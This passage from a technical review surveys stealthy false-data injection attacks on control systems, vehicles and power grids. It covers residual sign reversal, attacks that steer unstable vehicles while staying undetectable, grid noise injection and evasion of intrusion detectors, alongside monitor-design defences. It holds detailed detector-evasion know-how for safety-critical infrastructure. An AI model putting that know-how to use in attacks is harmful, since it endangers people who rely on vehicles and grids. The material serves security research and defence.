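Some earlier attack designs required only that the false residuals have the normal covariance. In *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation*, Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) showed why this condition is too weak when the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose the attacker multiplies a residual by f, between −1 and 1, and adds enough independent Gaussian noise to restore its variance. This injects a squared error of 2(1 − f) times the normal variance, which is greatest when f = −1 and the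 residual's sign is reversed. But the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, becomes f⁴ times its normal value. At f = ½ only a sixteenth of it remains, and a monitor that checks fourth moments can detect the change. Reversing the sign leaves the residual's distribution unchanged if that distribution is symmetric.

A sign reversal also leaves the size of every residual unchanged, so chi-squared alarms, and any others that use only the sizes, give exactly the same results as they would without the attack, whatever the noise distribution.

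Mairaj ud din and colleagues also considered an attacker who can alter only a fraction of the transmissions. If the residuals' signs are random and independent given their sizes, the added error is proportional to the reversed residuals' share of the total sum of squares, so the attacker does the most damage by reversing the largest ones. With Gaussian noise, reversing the largest 10% does 44% as much damage as reversing them all, while reversing a random 10% does 10% as much.

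This schedule can make the attack detectable if the noise is not Gaussian. The residuals of the Kalman filter are then still uncorrelated, but they may not be independent, and the sign of a large residual can help predict the next one. The product of two neighbouring residuals changes sign when the attack reverses only one of them, so the attack can create a correlation between neighbours. A monitor can look for this with a whiteness test, a standard check for correlation over time.

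A test on neighbouring residuals alone is a weak defence against an attacker who expects it. The attacker can reverse residuals in longer runs, so that fewer neighbouring pairs have only one residual reversed. *When Stealth Requires Memory* (Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) found that this kept 80–96% of the damage and cut the test's detection power by a factor of between 2.3 and 71. On data recorded from a real truck, it reduced the correlation between neighbours by a factor of up to 4.4.

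### Randomising the alarm threshold

*Optimal Stealthy Attack under KL Divergence and Countermeasure with Randomized Threshold* (Kung, Dey and Shi, 2017) proposed a defence that exploits the attacker's wish to stay hidden. If the defender accepts any divergence up to a fixed limit, the attacker can safely use all of it. If the defender instead draws the limit uniformly at random from between 0 and Δ, an attack with divergence D exceeds it with probability D/Δ, so every attack carries some risk.

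They also considered an attacker who weighs the probability of an alarm against the damage. They argue that if even the largest possible attack is worth less to the attacker than avoiding a certain alarm, the defender can make doing nothing the attacker's best choice. Their design makes the alarm probability rise in proportion to D, at least as steeply as the attacker's gain does at D = 0. However, damage in their model grows as the square root of D near zero, so its slope at zero is infinite and no proportional rise is steep enough. The alarm probability would have to grow at least as fast as a square root near zero. The scheme also assumes the defender can compare the divergence directly with a limit, but a real monitor would have to estimate it from data.

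### A likelihood-based design

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (Zhou and Hu, 2026) studies an attacker who can disturb both the state and the observations of a continuous-time process. The controller tries to keep the state close to a target without using too much effort, and the attacker tries to increase the combined penalty for deviation and effort. The damage therefore includes changes in the process's behavior as well as errors in the controller's estimates, whereas Bai and colleagues considered only estimation errors.

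Let ρ be the disturbance to the state and τ the disturbance to the observations. An observer who knew about the attack would estimate the state differently from the controller, and Δ is the gap between the two estimates. With one sensor of noise intensity σ², the attack gives the residuals a drift of HΔ + τ, where H converts a state into an expected observation. Zhou and Hu measure detectability by the expected log-likelihood ratio under the attack,

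½ E ∫ (HΔ + τ)²/σ² dt,

which is the KL divergence D(attacked‖baseline) of the whole record of residuals. The attacker minimises this divergence minus w times the controller's cost, plus a charge for the size of ρ. The weight w is on the effect here, so it corresponds to 1/λ in the penalised form used earlier.

For attacks fixed in advance, Zhou and Hu found that disturbances to the state are harder to detect than disturbances to the observations. An attack is invisible in the residuals only if HΔ + τ is zero at all times. If the attacker disturbs only the observations, this condition forces Δ to stay at zero, so τ must also be zero, which means there is no attack. If the attacker disturbs only the state, the condition is HΔ = 0, which allows any movement that the sensors do not register.

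This advantage exists only if the sensors miss some direction of movement. In both of Zhou and Hu's simulated systems, H is invertible, so the sensors register every direction and neither disturbance can be invisible by itself. The attacker can still make the two invisible together by pushing the state anywhere and setting τ = −HΔ, which is the kind of covert attack Anand and colleagues describe. The divergence is then zero for any ρ, and only the penalty on the size of ρ limits the damage. Zhou and Hu note that the problem has no solution without this penalty.

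Their simulations fit this explanation. In a one-dimensional process that tends to return to zero, the optimal attack visibly shifted the true state, but the controller's estimate hardly moved and the divergence was extremely small. The attack raised the controller's cost more than random noise or a sine wave did, and it was harder to detect. An adaptive version, which chose ρ from the observations as they arrived, did more damage than one fixed in advance, whereas real-time information could not raise the maximum estimation error in Bai and colleagues' problem.

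Zhou and Hu also explain why a chi-squared alarm can miss a drift in the residuals. The alarm adds up squared changes in the residual record over short intervals, and as the intervals shrink, noise dominates the sum. Suppose a constant drift is as likely to be present as absent, and when present it shifts the total change in the record by three standard deviations. A likelihood-ratio test designed for that exact drift is right 93% of the time, however finely the monitor divides the record. A chi-squared test that divides the record into 1,000 intervals is right only about 54% of the time.

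A real defender would not know ρ and τ. Zhou and Hu suggest a generalised likelihood-ratio test, which estimates the attack from the residuals and then calculates how much better the estimated attack explains them than normal operation does. They leave simulations of attacks against this test to later work. They did simulate a defender who learned exactly which attack had been used in each round and adjusted the controller for the next. The attacker redesigned the attack in response. The adjustments offset part of the damage, but the attacks grew larger and the controller's cost rose from round to round, with no sign of settling.

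## Vehicles and robots: large deviations from small statistical changes

A vehicle's position is the sum of its past movements, so small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one. Suppose a car uses a Kalman filter to estimate its distance from the centre of its lane. The residuals have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and at each step the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of the residual. An attacker who keeps every residual 1 cm too high, or 0.1 standard deviations, moves the estimate by an extra 2 mm per step. The controller steers to keep the estimate at the centre, so the real car drifts the other way. After 1,000 steps it is 2 m off course.

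If an attack biases each residual by 0.1 standard deviations, the divergence is 0.1²/2, or 0.005 nats per step. An alarm that goes off when a residual is more than 2.58 standard deviations from zero has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the attack raises its alarm rate only to 1.04%. Summing the squared residuals over 1,000 steps helps little, because the attack raises the sum by only about 0.2 of the sum's standard deviation. But if the residuals are independent, their signed average over those steps has a standard error of 0.032 standard deviations, so the bias shifts it by about 3.2 standard errors. A monitor that checks this average is right 94% of the time when an attack is as likely as not. An attack that evades energy tests, which measure the size of the residuals, may therefore be detected by other tests.

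### Limiting the evidence over all time

With a budget of 0.005 nats per step, Bai and colleagues' definition would count this attack as stealthy forever, although the evidence grows by 5 nats every 1,000 steps. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, proposed a stricter definition. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, at every time t, no monitor has a detection rate that exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than ε. The monitor may use all observations up to t. They proved that an attack meets this definition if the divergence of the whole history always satisfies

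D(attacked‖baseline) ≤ log(1/(1 − ε²)).

The difference between a monitor's detection rate and its false-alarm rate is at most the total variation distance, which is at most √(1 − e^(−D)) by the Bretagnolle–Huber bound. Under the condition, e^(−D) is at least 1 − ε², so the difference is at most ε.

If ε is 0.1 and an attack is as likely as no attack, the best monitor is right at most 55% of the time, however long it runs. The definition limits the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, not their ratio, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% might still detect up to 10.2% of attacks.

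The budget for ε = 0.1 is about 0.01 nats, which the constant bias uses up in two steps. The condition is conservative, since the bias meets the definition for six steps. However, no constant bias can meet it forever. An attacker can keep the total divergence finite only if the biases shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum.

### Unstable vehicles

A bias that shrinks over time can still cause increasing damage if the vehicle is unstable without its controller. Khazraei and Pajic (2022) note in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that many systems are unstable by nature or by design. An unstable aircraft, for example, can change altitude more easily.

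Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, studied an attacker who can alter every sensor reading and knows the system's state, commands and dynamics. They proved that for any ε above zero, an ε-stealthy attack can push the system arbitrarily far off course under two conditions:

- With the controller working normally, two runs that start in different states but have the same disturbances converge exponentially.
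- If two copies of the system receive the same commands and disturbances, some arbitrarily small differences between their starting states grow without limit.

In one attack, the false readings describe a fictitious copy of the vehicle that starts in a slightly different state. The controller stabilises the copy. The real vehicle receives commands meant for the copy, so nothing corrects the growing difference between them.

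For example, suppose the difference grows by 5% per step and random disturbances move the vehicle by a standard deviation of 1 per step. A starting difference of 0.02 grows to about 346 after 200 steps. The copy obeys the same laws as an ordinary vehicle, so all the evidence comes from its starting state. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence of the whole record is at most 0.02²/2, or 0.0002 nats, and the best monitor is right at most 50.5% of the time. Halving the starting difference quarters this bound and delays the damage by only 14 steps. (Khazraei and Pajic's general bound is looser. They also misprint the formula for the divergence between two Gaussians, but the error does not invalidate their result.)

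A smaller budget only delays the damage here, whereas it reduced the damage in Bai and colleagues' problem. The attack still needs some noise to mask it, because a monitor could in principle detect any change in a completely noiseless system.

A linear system with a working controller is open to the attack if it would be unstable without that controller. The attacker needs to know only how the state evolves and how the sensors respond to it, and needs to alter only the sensors that register the growing motion. A defender could therefore block this attack by protecting one sensor that registers every unstable motion.

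An attacker who has to estimate the state makes small errors in the false readings at every step. Khazraei and Pajic's bound on the divergence then grows with time, so it can guarantee stealth only for a limited period, although their theorem is worded as if it held for all time.

One simulation of a cart balancing a one-metre pole used two monitors, a chi-squared alarm and a cumulative-sum test that adds up evidence over time, both set to a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. An attack designed with a linear approximation became easier to detect as the pole tilted. At 23 degrees, the cumulative-sum test raised alarms almost ten times as often as normal. With the full nonlinear model, a smaller starting difference made the attack harder to detect but delayed the pole's fall.

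In another simulation, a quadrotor drone hovered at a height of 10 m. A starting difference of 0.00001 made it drift 20 m in 50 seconds, in a direction that depended on which part of the state the attacker had changed. Larger starting differences made detection more likely.

### Camera-guided control

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic extended the analysis to controllers that use camera images. The false images have to show what the camera would see from the fictitious state, for instance a road shifted to one side. The proofs show that such images would be enough for an attack, but not how to produce them.

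A better controller can make the attack easier to hide. A controller that quickly returns the system to its intended state also quickly corrects the fictitious copy, which limits the effect of the attacker's errors. Greater instability also helps the attacker, because the real system reaches an unsafe state sooner. Errors in the software that interprets the images hinder the attacker. For linear systems, Khazraei and colleagues found that larger errors of this kind weaken the attacker's guarantee of stealth but also make the controller perform worse when there is no attack.

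If an attacker knows a nonlinear system's dynamics but has no estimate of its current state, the guarantee of stealth weakens as the intended deviation grows. In a linear system, lacking this estimate is no disadvantage, because the best false readings do not depend on the current state.

In a simulated test, a neural network trained on 500 images estimated the angle of a pendulum. The theory guaranteed that an attack existed if the attacker's error in estimating the state was below 0.051. With an error of 0.05, the attack moved the pendulum into an unsafe position while the residuals stayed at their normal level. An attack that used only the dynamics did the same. The residuals came from a single chi-squared monitor, so the evidence that the attacks would evade other monitors comes mainly from the proof.

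These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a system that fails them may still be vulnerable. Khazraei and colleagues expect that a system stable without its controller can be secure, but leave the proof to later work.

### Attack and prevention as one problem

*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, by Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), treats the attacker and the controller as opponents in a game. The attacker alters the random disturbances that act on a vehicle, and the controller can observe the disturbances directly. If C is the cost of a run, such as a penalty for entering an unsafe area, the attacker maximises

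average of C under attack − λ · D(attacked‖baseline).

The greatest achievable value is

λ log E₀[e^(C/λ)],

where E₀ is the average over runs without an attack. The best attack multiplies the probability of each run by a factor proportional to e^(C/λ), which makes costly runs more common. Suppose a crash costs 1, everything else costs 0, and 1% of normal runs end in a crash. With λ = 0.5 the best attack raises the crash rate to 7%, at a divergence of 0.08 nats. With λ = 0.2 it raises the rate to 60%, at a divergence of 2.1 nats.

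The controller tries to minimise the same expression. When λ is large, the expression is close to the average cost of normal runs. When λ is small, rare, high-cost runs dominate it, so preparing for a stealthy attacker means guarding against rare accidents. In the example with λ = 0.2, reducing the normal crash rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the crash rate under the best attack from 60% to 13%.

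The path-integral method estimates such averages by simulating many runs and weighting them by their costs. It needs a simulator but no explicit equations for the vehicle. To calculate the controller's best response this way, Patil and colleagues have to assume that disturbances are strongest in the directions where the control cost is lowest, that λ is large enough, and that both sides know λ.

They found that the best attack adds a bias to the disturbances without changing their variance. In continuous time, a monitor that samples often enough can detect a change in variance with near certainty. By contrast, Bai and colleagues' best attack in discrete time increased the variance of the residuals.

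In one simulation, a wheeled robot drove to a target near an unsafe area. The robot never entered the area in 100 runs without an attack, but it did in some runs under attack, and in more runs when λ was lower. A controller designed to account for the attack kept the robot out. A simulation of a car on a road gave similar results.

Patil and colleagues caution that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over short horizons, because the Chernoff–Stein lemma leaves out terms that matter in a finite record. In the lane example, the lemma's exponent suggests that after 1,000 steps the best monitor misses the attack with probability e^(−5), or 0.7%. The actual probability is 20% when the false-alarm rate is 1%.

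### A vehicle attack learned from recordings

In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mairaj ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) tested attacks by an adversary who has no model of the vehicle, its filter or its monitor. The adversary can read the vehicle's internal network and overwrite messages from some sensors, because the network does not authenticate them. The adversary also has long recordings of normal driving under the same conditions as the attack.

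The attack is designed to evade energy tests, a class that includes chi-squared alarms, counts of how often residuals exceed a threshold, and cumulative-sum tests of residual size. This is a weaker form of stealth than that of Khazraei and colleagues, who require an attack to evade every monitor.

Mairaj ud din and colleagues proved that the effect of a constant residual bias depends on how the system carries errors forward. If a fraction a, below 1, of each error carries over to the next step, the accumulated error levels off at a/(1 − a) times the error added per step. If a is 1, as for a vehicle's position, the error grows without limit. In the lane example, which adds 2 mm per step, the error would level off at 1.8 cm if a were 0.9, instead of reaching 2 m after 1,000 steps.

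They also argue that an attack on an unstable system would be detected, because the false readings would have to move further and further from the true ones. But a monitor receives only the reported readings, and Khazraei and Pajic's result shows that these can look normal if the attacker alters every sensor that registers the motion.

A simulated attack on a small electric vehicle changing lanes at 20 km/h altered only the sensor that measured its sideways position. The vehicle moved up to 2.51 m off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane. The chi-squared alarm went off in 0.7% of readings, compared with 0.9% in normal driving.

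However, the average chi-squared statistic fell from 3.01 to 2.21, so the residuals were unusually small. An alarm triggered only by large residuals cannot detect this. If the statistics were independent and 3.01 was typical of such driving, a monitor that also checked for low values would register a shift of about 3.3 standard errors after only 100 readings.

The researchers also tested five intrusion detectors in simulation, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%.

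| Detector | Readings it used | Attack samples detected |
|---|---|---|
| CANet | Altered sensor only | 0.1% |
| INDRA | Altered sensor only | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | Several sensors | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | Several sensors | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | Several sensors | 27.9% |

Mairaj ud din and colleagues say the attack evaded all five detectors, but it fully evaded only the first two. The other three missed most individual samples, yet they raised alarms more than 20 times as often as in normal driving. In 100 samples, NeuroCAN would raise about 24 alarms instead of one, and a sequential test could combine them. The researchers had trained the last two detectors on labelled examples of this attack, which a real defender might not have.

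The researchers then tested an attack on a hardware rig, where a simulated truck under cruise control exchanged messages over a real vehicle network. The truck's speed deviated from normal by up to 7.7 km/h, but only 0.4% of residuals exceeded the alarm threshold. They did not test the five intrusion detectors on the rig.

The results suggest two defences. One is to check sensors against each other, since the three detectors that did so were the only ones to respond to the attack. The other is to stop an attacker from reading the sensors that the attack leaves unaltered. When the attack ran without those readings, the largest error in the lane-change simulation fell from 2.51 m to 0.83 m, less than the 0.9 m needed to leave the lane.

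## Power grids: reducing what the operator learns from measurements

Power grid operators constantly check sensors against each other, because the laws of electricity relate the readings from different parts of a network. An attacker who falsifies measurements therefore has to keep the false values consistent with each other and with any unaltered readings.

A grid can store little power, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Sensors across the network send readings to the operator, who uses them to estimate the state of the grid and schedule the generators (Sun, 2020, *Information-Theoretic Data Injection Attacks on the Smart Grid*).

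### False data that fit the network equations

In the simplest model, the state x is a list of voltage angles, one for each bus (a node such as a substation, where lines, generators and consumers connect). Differences in angle drive power along the lines. The sensors measure flows, the power on each line, and injections, the net power entering the grid at each bus. Their readings are

y = Hx + z,

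where the matrix H describes the network and z is sensor noise. There are more readings than unknown angles, so the operator takes the estimate x̂ that fits them best by least squares. The usual test then raises an alarm if the residuals, y − Hx̂, are too large overall.

Suppose three buses form a triangle of identical lines. In this model, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 equals the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3. An attacker who adds 5 units to the 1-to-3 reading alone breaks this rule and enlarges the residuals. Adding 5 units to both the 1-to-3 and 1-to-2 readings preserves the rule and leaves the residuals unchanged.

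Sun, Esnaola and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Learning Requirements for Stealth Attacks on Linearized State Estimation*, trace the general result to earlier work by Liu, Ning and Reiter. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of angle errors, the readings become H(x + c) + z. The estimate shifts by c and the residuals do not change, however large c is.

This attack is strictly stealthy only when the monitor checks residuals alone. An operator with past records also knows which states are usual, and would question data showing that a city's demand had doubled overnight. If the usual readings are Gaussian, the KL divergence grows with the square of the false change, as it did for a shift in neural activity.

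### Noise that imitates natural variation

In *Stealth Attacks on the Smart Grid*, Sun and colleagues designed an attack against an operator who knows this baseline. They assumed that the state is Gaussian with covariance Σ and that each sensor has noise variance σ², so the normal readings have covariance Σ_Y = HΣHᵀ + σ²I. The attacker adds Gaussian noise A, independent of the state, and minimises

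I(x; y + A) + λ · D(attacked‖baseline).

The first term is the mutual information between the grid's state and the altered readings. Esnaola, Perlaza and Sun (2021), in *Data-Injection Attacks*, favour this measure because it limits many methods of estimation, detection and learning at once. By the data-processing inequality, no later calculation on the same readings can recover the information that the noise has removed. For one Gaussian variable, every 0.35 nats of information lost doubles the smallest achievable error variance. The measure suits an attacker who wants to deprive the operator of information in general, but not one who wants to cause a particular wrong decision. It counts all information equally, whether or not it would have affected how the operator ran the grid.

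*Information-Theoretic Attacks in the Smart Grid* (Sun, Esnaola and colleagues, 2017) presented the first version of the attack, with λ = 1 and an objective borrowed from research on stealth communication. The best noise then has the same covariance as the natural variation in the readings, HΣHᵀ. An attacker could generate this noise by drawing a fictitious grid state at random and adding the readings it would produce to the real ones. Each addition has the form Hc, so it also leaves the least-squares residuals unchanged.

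For λ above 1, Sun and colleagues' published solution is noise with covariance (1/λ)HΣHᵀ, but this does not minimise their objective. With one sensor, signal variance s and attack noise of variance v, setting the derivative to zero gives

λv(v + σ²) = s(s + σ²).

This agrees with the published solution only at λ = 1. When sensor noise is negligible, v is s/√λ, which matches the version of the formula in *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (Ye, Esnaola and colleagues, 2022). With many sensors, the same equation gives the noise for each independent direction of variation in HΣHᵀ. The attacker puts most of the disturbance where natural variation is greatest, as does the attacker of a brain implant in the linear example.

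The table shows the exact solution for one sensor with a signal variance of 9 and a noise variance of 1.

| λ | Variance of attack noise | Information the operator gains (nats) | KL divergence (nats) | Smallest error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.32 | 0.129 | 4.74 |
| 10 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.0138 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.0008 | 1.34 |

At λ = 10, the published formula gives a noise variance of only 0.9. The operator gains 0.87 nats and the KL divergence is 0.0019, so the attacker's objective is 0.89, compared with the minimum of 0.77 given by the exact solution. The weaker attack is still efficient, but it is optimal for a λ of about 53 rather than 10.

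At the same level of detectability, random noise adds more error to the operator's estimate than a fixed false value does. Esnaola and colleagues also analysed attacks that add a fixed vector, against an operator who knows which vector to look for. In the one-sensor example, a shift of size a has a divergence of a²/20 nats, so a limit of 0.0138 nats allows a shift of 0.53. If the operator keeps using the normal estimator, this shift adds 0.22 to the mean squared error. Noise with the same divergence adds 2.06. The divergence of a shift is proportional to the mean squared error it adds, while the divergence of weak noise is proportional to the square of the mean squared error it adds, which is much smaller.

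### Detection in larger grids

With one sensor, the λ = 1 attack is hard to detect. When an attack is as likely as not, the best monitor is right 58% of the time, even though the attack removes nearly three quarters of the operator's information. Esnaola and colleagues report that simulations on standard model grids gave much higher detection rates, which is why they introduced the weight λ.

Evidence of the attack adds up across the grid. When sensor noise is negligible, the λ = 1 attack doubles the variance in every independent direction, and each direction adds 0.153 nats of evidence. A grid with 118 buses has 117 such directions, because only differences between angles matter, so a single set of readings gives 18 nats in total.

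The next table applies Esnaola and colleagues' detection formula to three of the IEEE test systems commonly used as benchmarks, assuming negligible sensor noise and a likelihood-ratio threshold of 2. The middle column shows the λ = 1 attack. The last column shows an attack with a tenth of that variance, which corresponds to λ = 10 in the published formula and λ = 100 in the exact solution.

| Test system | Attack noise equal to natural variation: detection rate (false-alarm rate) | Attack noise one tenth of natural variation: detection rate (false-alarm rate) |
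|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 66% (8%) | 1.6% (0.7%) |
| 30 buses | 84% (5%) | 6% (2.5%) |
| 118 buses | 99% (0.2%) | 28% (9%) |

Esnaola and colleagues' simulations included sensor noise, with signals 10 or 100 times as strong as the noise. The detection rate fell roughly linearly as λ rose through moderate values, and it fell more slowly in the 118-bus system than in the 30-bus one. They also proved that the rate falls exponentially once λ is large enough.

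To keep the same total divergence in a grid with p independent directions, the attacker must shrink the noise variance in proportion to 1/√p. For a budget of 0.02 nats in the 118-bus system, the attack noise can be only about 2.6% of the natural variation. Noise this small can still do considerable damage if the sensors are precise. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the sensor noise in every direction, the attack noise is more than twice the sensor noise and raises the smallest achievable error variance to about 3.6 times its normal value.

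### Attacks on a few sensors

The full solution requires the attacker to alter every reading, which is rarely feasible. If the attacker controls only some of the sensors, the false readings conflict with the true ones.

Suppose two sensors measure the same signal, again with variance 9, each with independent noise of variance 1. The operator normally gains 1.47 nats from the two readings. An attacker who adds noise of variance 2 to one sensor removes 0.19 nats and produces a KL divergence of 0.167. The divergence is high because the two readings normally differ only slightly, and the attack doubles the variance of their difference. An attacker who controls both sensors can add the same random number to each, which leaves their difference unchanged. This shared noise can have a variance of 10 at the same KL divergence, and it removes 1.16 nats. An attacker with one sensor can remove at most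 0.32 nats, however much noise they add, because the other sensor still works.

Ye and colleagues studied attackers who control only some of the sensors, using test systems with 9, 14 and 30 buses. Finding the best set of sensors means comparing a vast number of combinations, so their algorithms add one sensor at a time, choosing whichever most improves the attacker's objective. The operator lost less information when fewer sensors were compromised. When the attacker could correlate the noise across sensors, the disadvantage of controlling only some of them shrank exponentially as the number of compromised sensors grew. With independent noise, adding sensors made much less difference.

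*Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), assigns each sensor to a separate attacker who adds independent noise. The attackers take turns adjusting their noise levels in response to each other. The paper proves that this process converges to a single equilibrium, in which no attacker gains by changing alone. In simulations, the attackers together exceeded an acceptable divergence in the first round and then reduced their noise. The attackers don't need to share random numbers, but the model assumes that they can observe each other's choices and know the whole network.

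The attack is much weaker without shared noise. In the plotted results for a 9-bus grid, the operator's information fell from about 28 nats to no less than about 26.8, at divergences of up to about 0.25 nats. According to the solution for a single attacker, correlated noise on every sensor could cut the information to less than 6 nats at a divergence of 0.2 nats.

### Ranking sensors by vulnerability

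The same calculation identifies the readings that are most useful to an attacker. In *An information theoretic vulnerability metric for data integrity attacks on smart grids* (2022), Ye, Esnaola and colleagues define a sensor's vulnerability as the improvement in the attacker's objective when noise of a given variance v affects that sensor. If no other sensor is under attack, the improvement depends on the sensor only through

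w = (Σ_Y⁻¹)_jj,

the j-th diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. The KL cost is ½[vw − ln(1 + vw)], and the information removed is ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) − ½ ln(1 + vw). A smaller w reduces the cost and increases the loss, so the sensor with the smallest w is the most vulnerable for every λ and every v.

For Gaussian readings, 1/w is the variance that remains in a sensor's reading once the operator knows all the others. The most vulnerable sensor is therefore the one whose reading is hardest to predict from the others. In the example above, w is 0.1 for a lone sensor and rises to 0.53 when a second sensor measures the same signal.

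Ye and colleagues ranked the sensors in 9-bus and 30-bus systems with one or two randomly chosen sensors already under attack. The most vulnerable readings were always injections, and the least vulnerable were always line flows. This is probably because a flow reading enters the power balance at both ends of its line, while an injection reading enters only at its own bus. Injections at buses with few connections were less vulnerable than other injections, which fits this explanation because fewer uncertain flows are used to predict them. The average ranking changed little when other sensors were already under attack, particularly in the larger system. An operator could use such a ranking to decide which sensors to secure first.

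### Realism of the model

The evidence that states are Gaussian is partial. Sun and colleagues (2023) cite data from local distribution networks in which both the state and consumption looked Gaussian, but say that other quantities, such as reactive power, need more study. The simulations in these papers also use an artificial covariance, in which the correlation between buses i and j is ρ^|i−j| for some constant ρ. This correlation depends on how the buses are numbered, so two neighbouring buses with distant numbers would be almost uncorrelated unless ρ was close to 1. The reported detection rates and rankings could therefore change with real data.

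An attacker would have to learn the true covariance from past records. With 29 angles and 100 independent records, the bounds in Esnaola and colleagues allow the variance of the attack noise to range from 0.2 to 2.4 times its intended value, depending on the direction. With 1,000 records, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.4. These figures are optimistic for the attacker, because the analysis assumes noiseless records of the state and exact knowledge of H. To calculate H, the attacker needs the layout of the grid, the electrical properties of its lines and its current operating point.

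Linear equations are another approximation. The simulations set line resistances to zero and fix all voltages. Even with voltages fixed, the flow on a real line varies with the sine of the angle difference, so false data that fit the linear equations do not quite fit the true ones. Suppose the angle differences from bus 1 to bus 2 and from bus 2 to bus 3 of the triangle are both 0.1 radians, and an attacker uses the linear rule to raise the first to 0.3. The angle differences calculated from the three flows then disagree by about 0.006 radians, which an operator could detect with sensors accurate to 0.001 radians but not with sensors accurate to 0.01.

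*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) drops some of these assumptions. Its attacker has no internal model of the grid or its detector and can alter only some of the sensors, while the operator uses the full alternating-current equations. The attacker replaces the missing equations with a learned approximation of how power flows. The paper argues that evading a detector is a poor measure of success on its own, because an attack must also measurably change the operator's estimate.

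Learned attacks may leave a different trace, which is false data with too little noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) looks for this trace. If a neural network generates smooth readings that fit the equations almost perfectly, the residuals become unusually small. As in the vehicle simulation, an alarm needs a lower limit on the residuals as well as an upper one to detect this.

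The static model also omits correlation over time. The attacker draws new noise for every set of readings, but the state of a real grid often changes little between sets. Suppose the signal in the one-sensor example has a correlation of 0.99 between successive readings. The λ = 10 attack raises the variance of a single reading by 25%, from 10 to 12.5, but raises the variance of the difference between successive readings from 2.2 to 7.3. The KL divergence for that difference is 0.56 nats, about 40 times that for a single reading. An attacker could avoid this by making the noise change as slowly as the grid does, but would have to learn how the readings vary over time as well as across sensors.

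## Designing monitors against the least detectable attack

Most of the attacks on control systems, vehicles and grids are designed against a fixed monitor. A defender who expects an optimal attacker can choose the monitor so that even the best-hidden attack leaves as much evidence as possible. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) did this for an attacker who adds a constant bias to some of a system's sensors. They redesigned the filter that produces the residuals and left the controller unchanged, whereas Patil and colleagues redesigned the controller to limit the damage.

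For any given filter, the attacker picks the bias that achieves a required effect with the smallest KL divergence. The defender then solves a max-min problem by picking the filter that makes this smallest divergence as large as possible.

### The least visible bias

When the noise is Gaussian, a constant bias a shifts the average residual but leaves the residual's covariance Σ unchanged. If the shift is Φa, where Φ describes how the filter passes a bias on to the residual, the KL divergence of a single residual is ½(Φa)ᵀΣ⁻¹(Φa). Dong and Teixeira measure the effect by another quadratic form, aᵀWa, such as the squared error that the bias eventually causes in the defender's estimates. With Ψ = ½ΦᵀΣ⁻¹Φ, the attacker's problem is to

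minimise aᵀΨa subject to aᵀWa ≥ 1.

A larger bias than necessary only adds evidence, so the best attack has an effect of exactly 1. At that point the gradients of the two quadratic forms are parallel, which gives

Ψa = σWa

for some number σ. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ shows that the KL divergence equals σ, so the attacker chooses the eigenvector with the smallest generalised eigenvalue.

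Suppose two sensors have residuals with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the filter has not yet reacted to the attack, so Φ is the identity. A bias on sensor 2 displaces the system twice as far as the same bias on sensor 1, so the effect is a₁² + 4a₂². All the attacks in this table have an effect of 1.

| Bias on sensor 1 | Bias on sensor 2 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.863 |
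| 1 | 0 | 0.781 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.195 |
| 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.113 |

The top and bottom rows are the two eigenvectors. The least visible attack puts most of the bias on the more damaging sensor, but it also moves the other sensor in the same direction, because the two residuals normally rise and fall together.

As with correlated neural measurements, the attacker may also bias a sensor that has no effect on the target by itself, so that the readings keep their usual relationship. Dong and Teixeira's method covers this case, which their earlier work excluded.

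### Choosing the filter gain

The defender chooses the gain L, which sets how strongly each residual corrects the filter's next estimate. Dong and Teixeira calculate the evidence at three moments: when the attack begins, one step later, and after the filter has settled. At other times the formula contains high powers of L, which makes the problem harder to solve.

When the attack begins, the filter has not yet used a false reading, so the bias passes straight into the residual whatever the gain. The designer can then make the bias more visible only by reducing the residual's normal variation. The Kalman filter has the smallest residual covariance of any stable filter of this kind, in every direction at once. It therefore maximises the KL divergence of every bias at onset, including the least visible one, regardless of which sensors the attacker controls or what effect they want.

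One step after the bias begins, the filter has started adjusting its estimate to the false reading, which removes part of the bias from the residual. Once the filter settles, even less may remain. If the system contains an integrator, a state such as a vehicle's position that keeps its value unless something changes it, the bias can vanish from the residual entirely while the estimate stays wrong. In that case, the evidence just after onset is particularly important.

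In a system with one sensor, for example, the best gain changes with the choice of moment. Suppose the state keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and receives noise of variance 0.19, while the sensor has noise of variance 1. The attacker adds a bias of 1 to every reading.

| Gain | Error variance of the estimate | KL at onset (nats) | KL one step later | KL after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.273 (Kalman filter) | 0.44 | 0.348 | 0.184 | 0.025 |
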